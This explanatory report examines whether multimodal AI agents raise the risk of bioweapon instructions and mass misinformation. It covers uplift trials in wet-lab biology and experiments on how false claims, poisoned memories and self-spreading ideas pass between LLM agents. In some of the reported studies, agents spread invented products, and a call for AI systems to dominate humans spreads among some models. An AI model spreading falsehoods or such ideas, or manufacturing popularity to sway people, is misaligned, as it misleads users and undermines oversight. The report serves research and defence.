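# Misuse of multimodal AI agents: do AI-written dangerous instructions and mass misinformation change the threat?

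## What are multimodal agents, and what would count as a changed threat?

A multimodal agent is an AI system that handles images, sound or video as well as text, and that takes actions instead of only answering questions, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code. Misuse means deliberately using such a system to cause harm. Researchers and governments worry most about two kinds of misuse, AI-written dangerous instructions and mass misinformation.

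In one case, somebody who wants to hurt people uses several agents to develop a recipe for a poison or a pathogen. One agent searches the literature, another writes the instructions, another checks photographs of the work for mistakes, and agents elsewhere pass the text on. In the other, somebody uses a group of agents to sway a public debate shortly before a vote. The agents write false claims, make pictures and voices to support them, post under hundreds of invented names and reply to one another to make the claims look popular.

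The parts for both already exist. OpenAI (2026) describes its "dots" as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Agents also interact publicly on Moltbook, a social network where only agents post, which had more than two million registered agents according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts from the site and found that 18.4% contained wording that could prompt another agent to act. A single word such as "use", "run" or "should" was enough to count a post, so the figure includes harmless tips as well as anything dangerous. Manik and Wang also had no record of whether any agent followed a post's instructions.

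Several agents that exchange messages form a multi-agent system, whether somebody built them to cooperate or they met on a shared platform. Most of them run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting model behind most chatbots. In a group, unlike with a single chatbot, one model's output becomes the next one's input. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that small errors can grow along such a chain even when every model in it behaves well alone, because most safety work deals with one model answering one person. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but doesn't measure its size.

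Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person or agent spreading it means to deceive. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it, and it may well use true material too. Investigators grade how far an operation has spread on the six-category Breakout Scale.

### Better than a search engine?

Libraries held dangerous chemistry and governments spread lies long before chatbots existed, so a dangerous text from an AI system does not by itself show that anyone is in more danger than before. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise have. For most people, the best other tool is a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) argue in *The PPOu Framework* that if a system reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon, but a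 simple web search does too, the system is of limited extra use to a bad actor.

Their example of a missing comparison is a 2023 classroom exercise. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, along with instructions for making them, and policymakers and the press took notice. But the exercise did not test whether the chatbot helped more than Google. Later studies that did make a comparison gave less clear results. People without AI can also do unexpectedly well in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, which left the AI little room to help.

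Many studies therefore use an internet-only control, a group that can use the web but no AI model. This comparison needs to specify which year's web it means. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, compares biological and chemical help from AI with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. OpenAI still applied the framework when it released its model GPT-6 Astra (*Safety overview*, 2026). Another threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

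These two baselines diverge over time. A comparison with 2021 includes all the help that AI has added since then. A comparison with whatever is public today measures a new model against last year's models, so it may look harmless only because those were already useful. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. One of them called this a "boiling frog" problem, because the reference point rises gradually and hides a large total change. The moving baseline suits a company deciding whether one more model makes things worse, but the 2021 baseline is the right one for the comparison with libraries and search engines.

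Readers also need to check what an author means by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a RAND paper used the word for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely used it, meant the improvement of one model over another.

Uplift can be measured in relative or absolute terms, and the two can rank tasks differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 person in 100 finishes a hard task with a search engine and 3 in 100 finish it with AI. The relative uplift is threefold, and the absolute uplift is 2 percentage points, meaning 2 more people in every 100 succeed. On an easier task, 40 in 100 finish with a search engine and 60 with AI. The relative uplift is only 1.5-fold, but the absolute uplift is 20 percentage points.

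Studies report results both as ratios and as percentage points. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 in one trial, and a ratio of 4.16 for novices' accuracy in another study, which took place entirely on computers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* uses percentage points, including 18 for novices on its easiest task, though most of its estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance. Nobody can tell from a ratio alone how many people succeeded, and a success rate near zero is still near zero after it triples. But a small increase may matter more than a large one if the task is dangerous enough, so 2 points on a task where a single success could kill thousands may matter more than 20 points on a harmless one.

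### From output to harm

Even a large uplift at one task can fail to cause harm, because at least five things have to happen first: an agent produces the content, the content is correct or at least credible, it reaches someone, that person acts on it, and the act succeeds. For the dangerous recipe, acting means getting the materials and doing the work, and success means the product works and reaches its victims. For the false claim, acting may only mean staying at home on polling day, and success means enough people do so to change something.

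The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, similarly describes harm as the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which models help with. It adds that existing barriers, such as controls on dangerous materials, may matter much more than the model.

In an invented example, each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. AI then raises the chance of success to 90% for some of the steps.

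| Chance at each step (invented) | Chance that harm follows |
|---|---|
| All five at 50% | about 3% |
| One at 90%, four at 50% | about 6% |
| Four at 90%, one at 50% | about 33% |
| All five at 90% | about 59% |

Help with one step nearly doubles the chance of harm but still leaves it small, while help with every step multiplies it almost nineteenfold. One step that remains hard can cancel the gains from the others. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success but the fifth, such as getting a controlled material, has only a 5% chance, the chance of harm is back at about 3%. So a chatbot that writes flawless instructions may change little, but an agent that helps the person from the first question to the last correction could change a great deal.

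By the same arithmetic, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that weak performance on a single step can be a strong sign that a model will do badly at the whole task. A model that succeeds at one step may still fail at any of the others.

Multiplying the success rates like this is correct only if the steps are independent, and in practice they aren't, because an attacker's skill affects every step. Suppose half of would-be attackers are competent and complete each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half are incompetent and complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate at every step is still 50%, and multiplying those averages predicts that 3% of attackers will complete all five. But about 30% would, almost all of them from the competent half.

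People can also try again, and someone who gets five attempts at a step with a 50% chance of success will pass it 97% of the time. But an error in the instructions can ruin every later step, however careful the person is.

The two cases also differ in how many chances there are to succeed. An attacker following dangerous instructions has one attempt, or a few, but someone spreading a false claim can aim it at a million people and doesn't need any particular one of them to act on it. If each person had a 3% chance of acting on the claim, about 30,000 would.

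### Three ways the threat could change

Under OpenAI's framework, a harm is "net new" if the same kind of actor could not have caused it with existing tools at the same scale and cost. These conditions give three ways AI could change the threat: it could enable more people to cause harm, help people who can already cause harm to cause more of it, or make the same harm cheaper or faster.

The case for worrying about novices rests mostly on how many of them there are. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argued this using what they called a dumb simple model. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, then 300 million Americans include 300 such people, while the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs include 0.2. On those figures, novices are the greater danger unless their chance of success is less than 1/1,500 of an expert's. It may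 well be that low if novices fail at every practical step, which is why so much research tests what novices can do. Someone replying to the comment accepted the arithmetic but argued that timing matters, because help for experts is a leading indicator.

It is harder to study whether AI helps already capable people do more harm. A trained biologist who gets further with AI, or a propaganda office that uses it to start working in ten languages, does not increase the number of attackers but may still do much more damage. According to an account published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, trials with experts lag behind because expert teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the work is new. The shortage of evidence that AI helps experts is therefore only a weak reason to think it does not.

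Cost and speed matter most for influence operations, because plenty of people can already write false claims. Goldstein and Sastry point to a 2023 cost model in which a propagandist's savings from an LLM depend on how much of the output is usable and how likely using the model is to expose the operation. A propagandist who discards most of the drafts, or gets caught sooner because of them, saves little.

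Whether any of this could happen and whether it has happened are separate questions. Goldstein and Sastry distinguish between whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way. Forecasts often get the last of these wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American government analysts feared public encryption code would let the Soviets break into US networks, but instead criminals used encryption to hide.

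### How to read a trial

The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from trials that randomly assign volunteers to use either an AI model or only the internet. The groups should therefore not differ systematically in talent, patience or schooling. If the AI group does better by more than luck would explain, access to AI is the likely cause. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not would be much weaker evidence, because those who chose it may be keener and might have done better anyway.

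A confidence interval indicates how much of a trial's result could be due to chance. In an invented trial, 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but a different set of volunteers would have given a somewhat different number. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Because this interval includes zero, researchers would call the result "not statistically significant". That does not mean AI made no difference, since a gain of 20 points fits the data as well as no gain does. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points, which excludes zero.

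Most trials in this field are closer to the small one. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and some laboratory pilots had ten or fewer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval, not only whether there was one. It also sets a stricter threshold for new claims: a result that chance alone would produce once in 200 trials, instead of the usual once in 20. This protects against false alarms but, with groups this small, makes real effects easier to miss, which is a difficult trade-off when the effect is help with a weapon.

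Even a narrow interval applies only to the people, task and model in the trial. The volunteers are often students, and researchers cannot recruit terrorists. A study has to pick one route to a harmful result, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. People in control groups also cheat by using AI. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot, while patients who are not given the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere. The developer may also update the model without notice during the trial.

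The most important limit of a trial for policy is that it measures what people can do with a given model now. Those who decide on the model's release usually want to know what people will be able to do with it in a few years, after practice. Another interviewee thought that a complete beginner with AI would show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

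## How do false claims and risky instructions spread between AI agents?

A false claim or a dangerous instruction may pass through many agents before any person sees it. An agent reads or invents the claim and states it in a message. Other agents treat the message as evidence. Some save the claim in memory or publish it, and more agents find it later, often with no sign of where it came from.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to promote the claim that the electronics company Xiaomi had released a wristband called the "Smart Band Rowan" in 2022. The wristband does not exist. The agent published an article about it on a simulated web. A second agent, which had no such orders, searched for the claim and found the article alongside two genuine pages about other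 Xiaomi bands. It answered "uncertain" because no independent source confirmed that the Rowan existed.

One round later, a neighbouring agent told the second agent that it accepted the claim. A new search returned three articles about the Rowan, all written by agents in the experiment and based on the original invented claim. The second agent had been sensibly cautious before, but it mistook these articles for three independent sources, accepted the claim and published its own article.

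### When a claim grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number to tell whether a disease will spread, and it works for claims as well. For a claim, it is the average number of new agents that each accepting agent convinces. It equals the number of times each accepting agent repeats the claim, multiplied by the number of new agents each message reaches and the share of them that accept it. The claim keeps spreading if the reproduction number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

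Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent that accepts a claim repeats it in two messages, and each message reaches 5 new agents. If 8% of those agents accept the claim, the reproduction number is 5 × 0.08 × 2 = 0.8. The table starts with 100 agents that accept the claim and tracks its spread over ten rounds.

| Share that accept (invented) | Reproduction number | New accepters in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
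|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8 | 11 | 457 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 619 | 3,215 |

Raising the share of agents that accept from 8% to 12% makes the total seven times as large. Small changes in that share can therefore matter a lot when the number is close to 1, but hardly at all when it is far below 1.

The growth eventually stops because more and more messages reach agents that have already heard the claim. Even after accounting for this, the textbook model overstates how far false claims spread among people. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) notes that misinformation often spreads slowly and without reaching everyone.

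More contacts can push a claim over the threshold for spreading without making any agent more gullible. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested this with six copies of the model grok-4.3. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and one agent sent its neighbours a false answer with a stated reliability of 80%. The agents always followed the more reliable source, so the design fixed the share that accepted the false answer at one third. On average, the sender convinced 0.667 agents when it had two neighbours, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five.

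Even so, when Niu and colleagues let 12 of their 36 tasks run to the end, the claim reached at most a third of the other agents on average, because the rest had better sources and kept rejecting it. If some agents are immune, a reproduction number above 1 at the start is a poor guide to how far a claim will eventually spread.

Extra contacts increase spread only if they bring extra messages. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent splits a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, adding contacts does not change the reproduction number. Agents also use their contacts to catch mistakes, so cutting contacts can make them less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, agents that are each right 65% of the time need 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. With that many neighbours, the reproduction number is 0.64 if a third of the exposed agents accept a falsehood, but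 1.28 if two thirds do.

Correction slows the spread of errors. In the model from *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an error starts to spread when the chance of passing it on, multiplied by a measure of how connected the network is, exceeds the rate at which agents drop or correct it. The researchers planted errors in teams of cooperating agents and fitted this model to the results. The correction rate was between 0 and 2.5% per round, and the error ended up in the work of 82% to 100% of the agents, depending on how the team was organised. However, these agents were building on each other's work to finish a shared task, which gave them more reason to trust a message than strangers on a public platform have.

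### What debate does to a falsehood

Developers sometimes have several agents debate a question, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when no agent means to deceive but some have read something false.

The study used 1,142 questions on everyday reasoning, factual knowledge and moral judgment. For each, a model wrote a false statement pointing to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, propaganda and conspiracy theory, which gave 10,278 misleading passages. Three open-weight models, Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS, answered the questions.

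A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler typically lowered it by at most 6 points, so extra text alone does not explain the harm. Agents did about as badly when the false statement was plain as when it was written as propaganda, which suggests that rhetorical skill adds little when the reader is a model.

In the debates, three agents discussed a question for up to five turns after none, one, two or all of them had read the false passage. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote among three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of answers exposed to the passage. A group with one misinformed agent usually still gets the answer right after a debate, but that alone doesn't show that discussion helped, because the other two agents can outvote the misinformed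 one without it.

When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a plain vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 when the debate ended in a vote. The misinformed agent loses a plain vote two to one, but a debate gives it several turns to persuade another agent.

With two or three misinformed agents, debate often scored higher than the vote, by up to 0.24, or by up to 0.29 when the last speaker's answer was taken as the group's. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS benefited on all three kinds of question. Llama-3.3 benefited on the moral questions but did slightly worse with debate than with the vote on everyday reasoning. Even with debate, groups in which every agent had read the falsehood still scored 0.16 to 0.45 below a single agent that had not read it.

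Uninformed agents switched answers no more often when they disagreed with a misinformed agent than when they disagreed with each other. But the misinformed agents had more chances to change a peer's answer, because they disagreed with their peers in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for pairs of uninformed agents. In groups of three with one misinformed agent, there were 0.17 to 0.53 switches to its answer per debate, with only two other agents who could switch.

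Becker and colleagues also tried two simple defences. The first was a sentence warning the agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the falsehood, this warning recovered up to 0.18 in accuracy under voting and up to 0.28 under the last-speaker rule. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true. The second was an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the others had given their answers. This never raised accuracy.

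These estimates of the damage are probably high. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged truly misleading, and on the reasoning and moral questions, those passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other passages did. The falsehoods were also about quiz questions rather than medicine or elections, where models may have learned to be more cautious.

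### Search results and memory

A published article or a saved note can mislead agents long after a debate of a few turns has ended. Yu and colleagues tested this with 540 invented claims, which ranged from plausible products like the Rowan wristband to impossibilities such as a largest prime number. In each run, one agent promoted a claim to five others that had not been told to support it. Over ten rounds, the agents searched the simulated web, exchanged messages, updated private memories, and published an article whenever they accepted the claim.

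The table covers six of the ten models. It gives the share of claims each model accepted when asked directly, with no messages or articles to read, and the average share of agents that accepted the claims after ten rounds.

| Model | Asked directly | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
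| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Qwen3-32B was the easiest of these models to mislead, though it would have ranked among the safest if each model had been tested alone. Bigger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Within the Qwen family, acceptance rose from 85.0% at 8 billion parameters to 94.5% at 32 billion.

The false claims were easy to accept because no search could contradict them. The simulated web held genuine pages on related subjects, but none mentioned the invented thing. It is not foolish in that situation to believe an article that says a company released a wristband, and many people would. It is more worrying that agents running on Qwen models accepted, on average, 82.4% of the impossible claims.

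The evidence that the agents infected one another is also weaker than it looks. Yu and colleagues switched the channels on and off for the small model Qwen3-8B. It accepted 85.0% of claims with search alone and 27.5% with conversation alone. With search, conversation and memory together it accepted 84.4%, which fell only to 83.1% when the misled agents published nothing. So nearly all of the acceptance came from the promoter's own articles. A page on a shared web can reach every agent that searches, so a claim can spread widely without a reproduction number above 1. Copies may matter more to a cautious model like GPT-5.5, which rejected the claim about the Rowan after one article but accepted it after three.

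How often agents accept a false claim also depends on which model writes and promotes it. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 accepted 10.0% of a sample of 100 claims when the promoter ran on Qwen3-8B. In the same kind of network, they accepted 47.2% of the full set of claims when the promoter also ran on Claude Opus 5.

When Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter halfway through, leaving its articles and the other agents' memories in place, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point five rounds later. Correcting the specific claim worked better. An article refuting it lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and a notice sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. Banning an account from a platform therefore leaves most of the problem in place.

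Memory seems to play a small part in these results, though the test lasted only ten rounds. Agents with memory and no other channel accepted 6.6% of claims, but they saw no messages or articles, so they had nothing false to remember. Outside the laboratory, memory can carry a claim from one day to the next. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, reports that OpenClaw, the software behind the agents on the social network Moltbook, keeps long-term notes and daily logs. An agent starts each session by reading the logs for that day and the day before.

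*ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that an agent may reuse a fact many times after writing it down once, and an error becomes a false premise each time. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents also drop the source when they compress what they have read into short statements, so hearsay is recorded as fact. Later steps then respond to how confident the statement sounds. In all five models tested, one wrong memory persisted through all the later steps.

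Keeping the original images helps protect an agent from errors in its memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that put errors into the memory of an agent that works with images and text. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited them. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images supported the right answer. The experiment covered one model and 20 scenes.

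Screening facts before they enter memory does not keep out every falsehood. *ConsistencyGate* proposes asking the model several times whether its source supports a fact, and saving the fact only if the answers mostly agree. This reduced the number of invented facts in memory, but a lie that appears in the source would still pass. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested memory shared by several agents and found that rules based on agreement, consistency or the authority of the source each let some falsehoods in. A second source could get a claim admitted even if that source was an exact copy of the first, repeating the Rowan mistake.

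The problem extends beyond invented products to facts that anyone can check. An earlier benchmark, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), found that nearly all the agents it tested were highly vulnerable to shared false memories of such facts, especially on ambiguous or specialised subjects.

### Risky instructions

Unlike a claim, an instruction requires the receiving agent to do something. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. They used a team of six agents working on a shared software project and a long chain of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings.

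Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but no agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 adopted it. Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread more widely. When an idea had to pass through one go-between to reach the rest of the software team, it usually stopped there. Even agents that had adopted a harmful idea rarely took seriously harmful actions. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

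By their rule, such an idea tends to spread once agents meet more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of passing it on at each meeting. At a 5% chance, that means more than 20 meetings. Today's low rates are therefore less reassuring for a network in which each agent meets hundreds of others.

The ideas changed as they passed between agents. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a note about the computer systems that the agents ran on. These changes ought to hinder dangerous instructions more than false claims, because a rumour survives rewording but a technical procedure may fail if one quantity changes. This would not apply if the agents forwarded the text intact. None of these experiments directly tested whether instructions are harder to pass on than false claims.

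A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made the agents almost totally immune to them. The one-sentence warning in the debates had a much weaker effect, and Yu and colleagues found that a general reminder to judge independently did even less, lowering acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. The likely reason is that warned agents can recognise a strange message urging them to recruit others more easily than an ordinary-looking article about a wristband.

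Simulations from 2024 had already suggested that harmful behaviour could spread through large populations of agents that read images, as Niu and colleagues mention.

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from Moltbook. In data on 14,490 agents there, Manik and Wang used a word list that flagged 7,173 posts, or 18.4% of the total. One everyday word was enough to flag a post, so the list catches posts telling agents that they must never share passwords and misses dangerous suggestions that avoid the listed words. The 18.4% figure measures how often agents write in the language of advice, and someone would have to read the posts to find out how much of the advice was bad.

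Manik and Wang also sorted the 5,712 comments in their data by keyword. Most were neutral. Agreement was more common than caution overall, and insults were rare. Posts with instruction wording drew a larger share of warnings and slightly less agreement than other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as an early form of social regulation among agents. They may be right, but keyword sorting can't separate a warning about the post from a comment that merely contains the word "unsafe", and posts about running software are likely to attract such comments anyway.

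The replies in the data may also be unrepresentative. The data has about one comment for every seven posts, whereas the site-wide totals Wieczorek gives for March 2026 work out at about seven comments per post. Those comments were unevenly spread, and other studies Wieczorek reviews found that most posts got few or no replies. They also found that agents moved over time from answering each other to broadcasting their own messages. The lack of replies limits how far a claim can spread through them, though agents may read and store posts they never answer.

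### Copying what others do

Agents can also spread behaviour without making any claim, by copying their neighbours. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues compared how five language models and people are influenced by others in a study published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. According to a Russian newspaper's account, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), the researchers reused data from two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people judged energy policies after learning how many others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a new messaging app, knowing how many of their acquaintances already used it. The models then faced the same choices.

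The models generally had a lower threshold, so it took fewer examples of other people's choices to sway them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with ten contacts switches apps once five of them have, while an agent switches after three. When the agent switches, each of its human contacts needs one fewer person to reach five. A few agents can influence people's choices this way without arguing for anything, and coordinated fake accounts exploit the same tendency to follow apparent popularity.

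Feng and colleagues simulated how behaviour spreads on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, in 155,520 variants. The behaviour spread further as the share of AI agents rose, and even a fairly small share made a difference. But the simulations represented people only as thresholds for adopting a behaviour, and the researchers released no agents on real platforms. Their examples, an energy policy and a messaging app, were also neither false nor dangerous. We don't yet know whether people respond in the same way to neighbours they know or suspect to be machines.

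All of these studies record what agents answer, write, store or do inside a test, and none measures harm to people. Yu and colleagues also asked the misled agents for recommendations, which no customer read. The nonexistent item appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of the answers, depending on the model and on whether it searched again.

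## Do AI-written instructions help people do dangerous laboratory work?

The earliest trials tested people's plans and answers on paper, without any laboratory work. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots. Plans scored slightly lower with one chatbot and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the same year OpenAI tested 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students on similar questions. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. The models used in both trials are now several generations old.

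### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of hands-on laboratory ("wet-lab") work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

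Before the draw, everyone had safety training and a four-hour course in using LLMs. They then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve in each task but not how, and they had to work out which of the supplied materials they needed. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The study had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for the work of building a virus. Someone who fails any of these could not build a virus, so the main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

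| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
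| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

Every interval in the table includes zero. The AI group came closest to a clear lead in keeping cells alive, and it also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at this task with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which makes significance easier to reach, and did not correct for testing several tasks. The result is suggestive but would not meet the stricter one-in-200 standard that some methodologists recommend for new claims.

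Nine completions of the core tasks are far too few to settle whether AI helped. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. The confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time and a tripling 73%.

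The trial rules out the gain of nearly 22 percentage points that its designers had planned for, because the upper end of the interval for the difference is about 7 points. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn large numbers of beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval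 of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers added this analysis because the main result was so uninformative, and an analysis chosen afterwards deserves less trust than one fixed in advance. Even if the estimate of 1.42 is correct, AI would raise a success rate of 7% only to about 10%.

People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 16 of 17 steps instead, but shows the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because a person who gets past an early step is more likely to be counted at every later one. It does suggest that AI helped people get started, which might benefit somebody with a year to spare more than volunteers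 with eight weeks.

Active Site made the work easier than a real attack by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplifying some of the work, and never asking anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the rules also forbade studying at home, whereas an attacker could practise for as long as it took. Only four people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI, so cheating probably did not hide much of an effect.

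### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The result led to disagreement about why AI had helped so little. Some took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, is the real barrier to biological weapons. If they are right, improving written instructions will not change much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

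In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND published a reanalysis of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked most closely at the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing anything by hand. Everything they needed to make that choice was available on a computer, so an LLM should have been well suited to helping with it.

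Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original data recorded 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task. This looked like strong support for the tacit knowledge view, because 44 people seemed to have had the right materials but failed at the lab work.

But the notebooks showed that many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. If the 12 successes are counted against those 29 people instead of 56, the success rate for the hands-on part rises from 21% to 41%.

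Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped better with badly written questions, the kind beginners tend to ask. Hong and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem with the earlier models' advice, since people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones.

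If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%, clearly above the 18% for people who used the internet alone. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well despite poor advice may also have been more careful at the bench.

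But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Clumsy technique, lack of time and bad luck could all have contributed, and the newest model cannot fix all of these problems remotely. Wrong advice from AI explains why the AI group did no better than the group without AI, but it does not explain why the task was hard, since the people without AI received no such advice and mostly failed too.

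The cell task is a problem for the tacit knowledge argument. Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep samples uncontaminated and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, so Hong and colleagues expected novices to find the task difficult. But more than half of those without AI completed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some of what people call tacit knowledge seems hard to describe but fairly easy to show.

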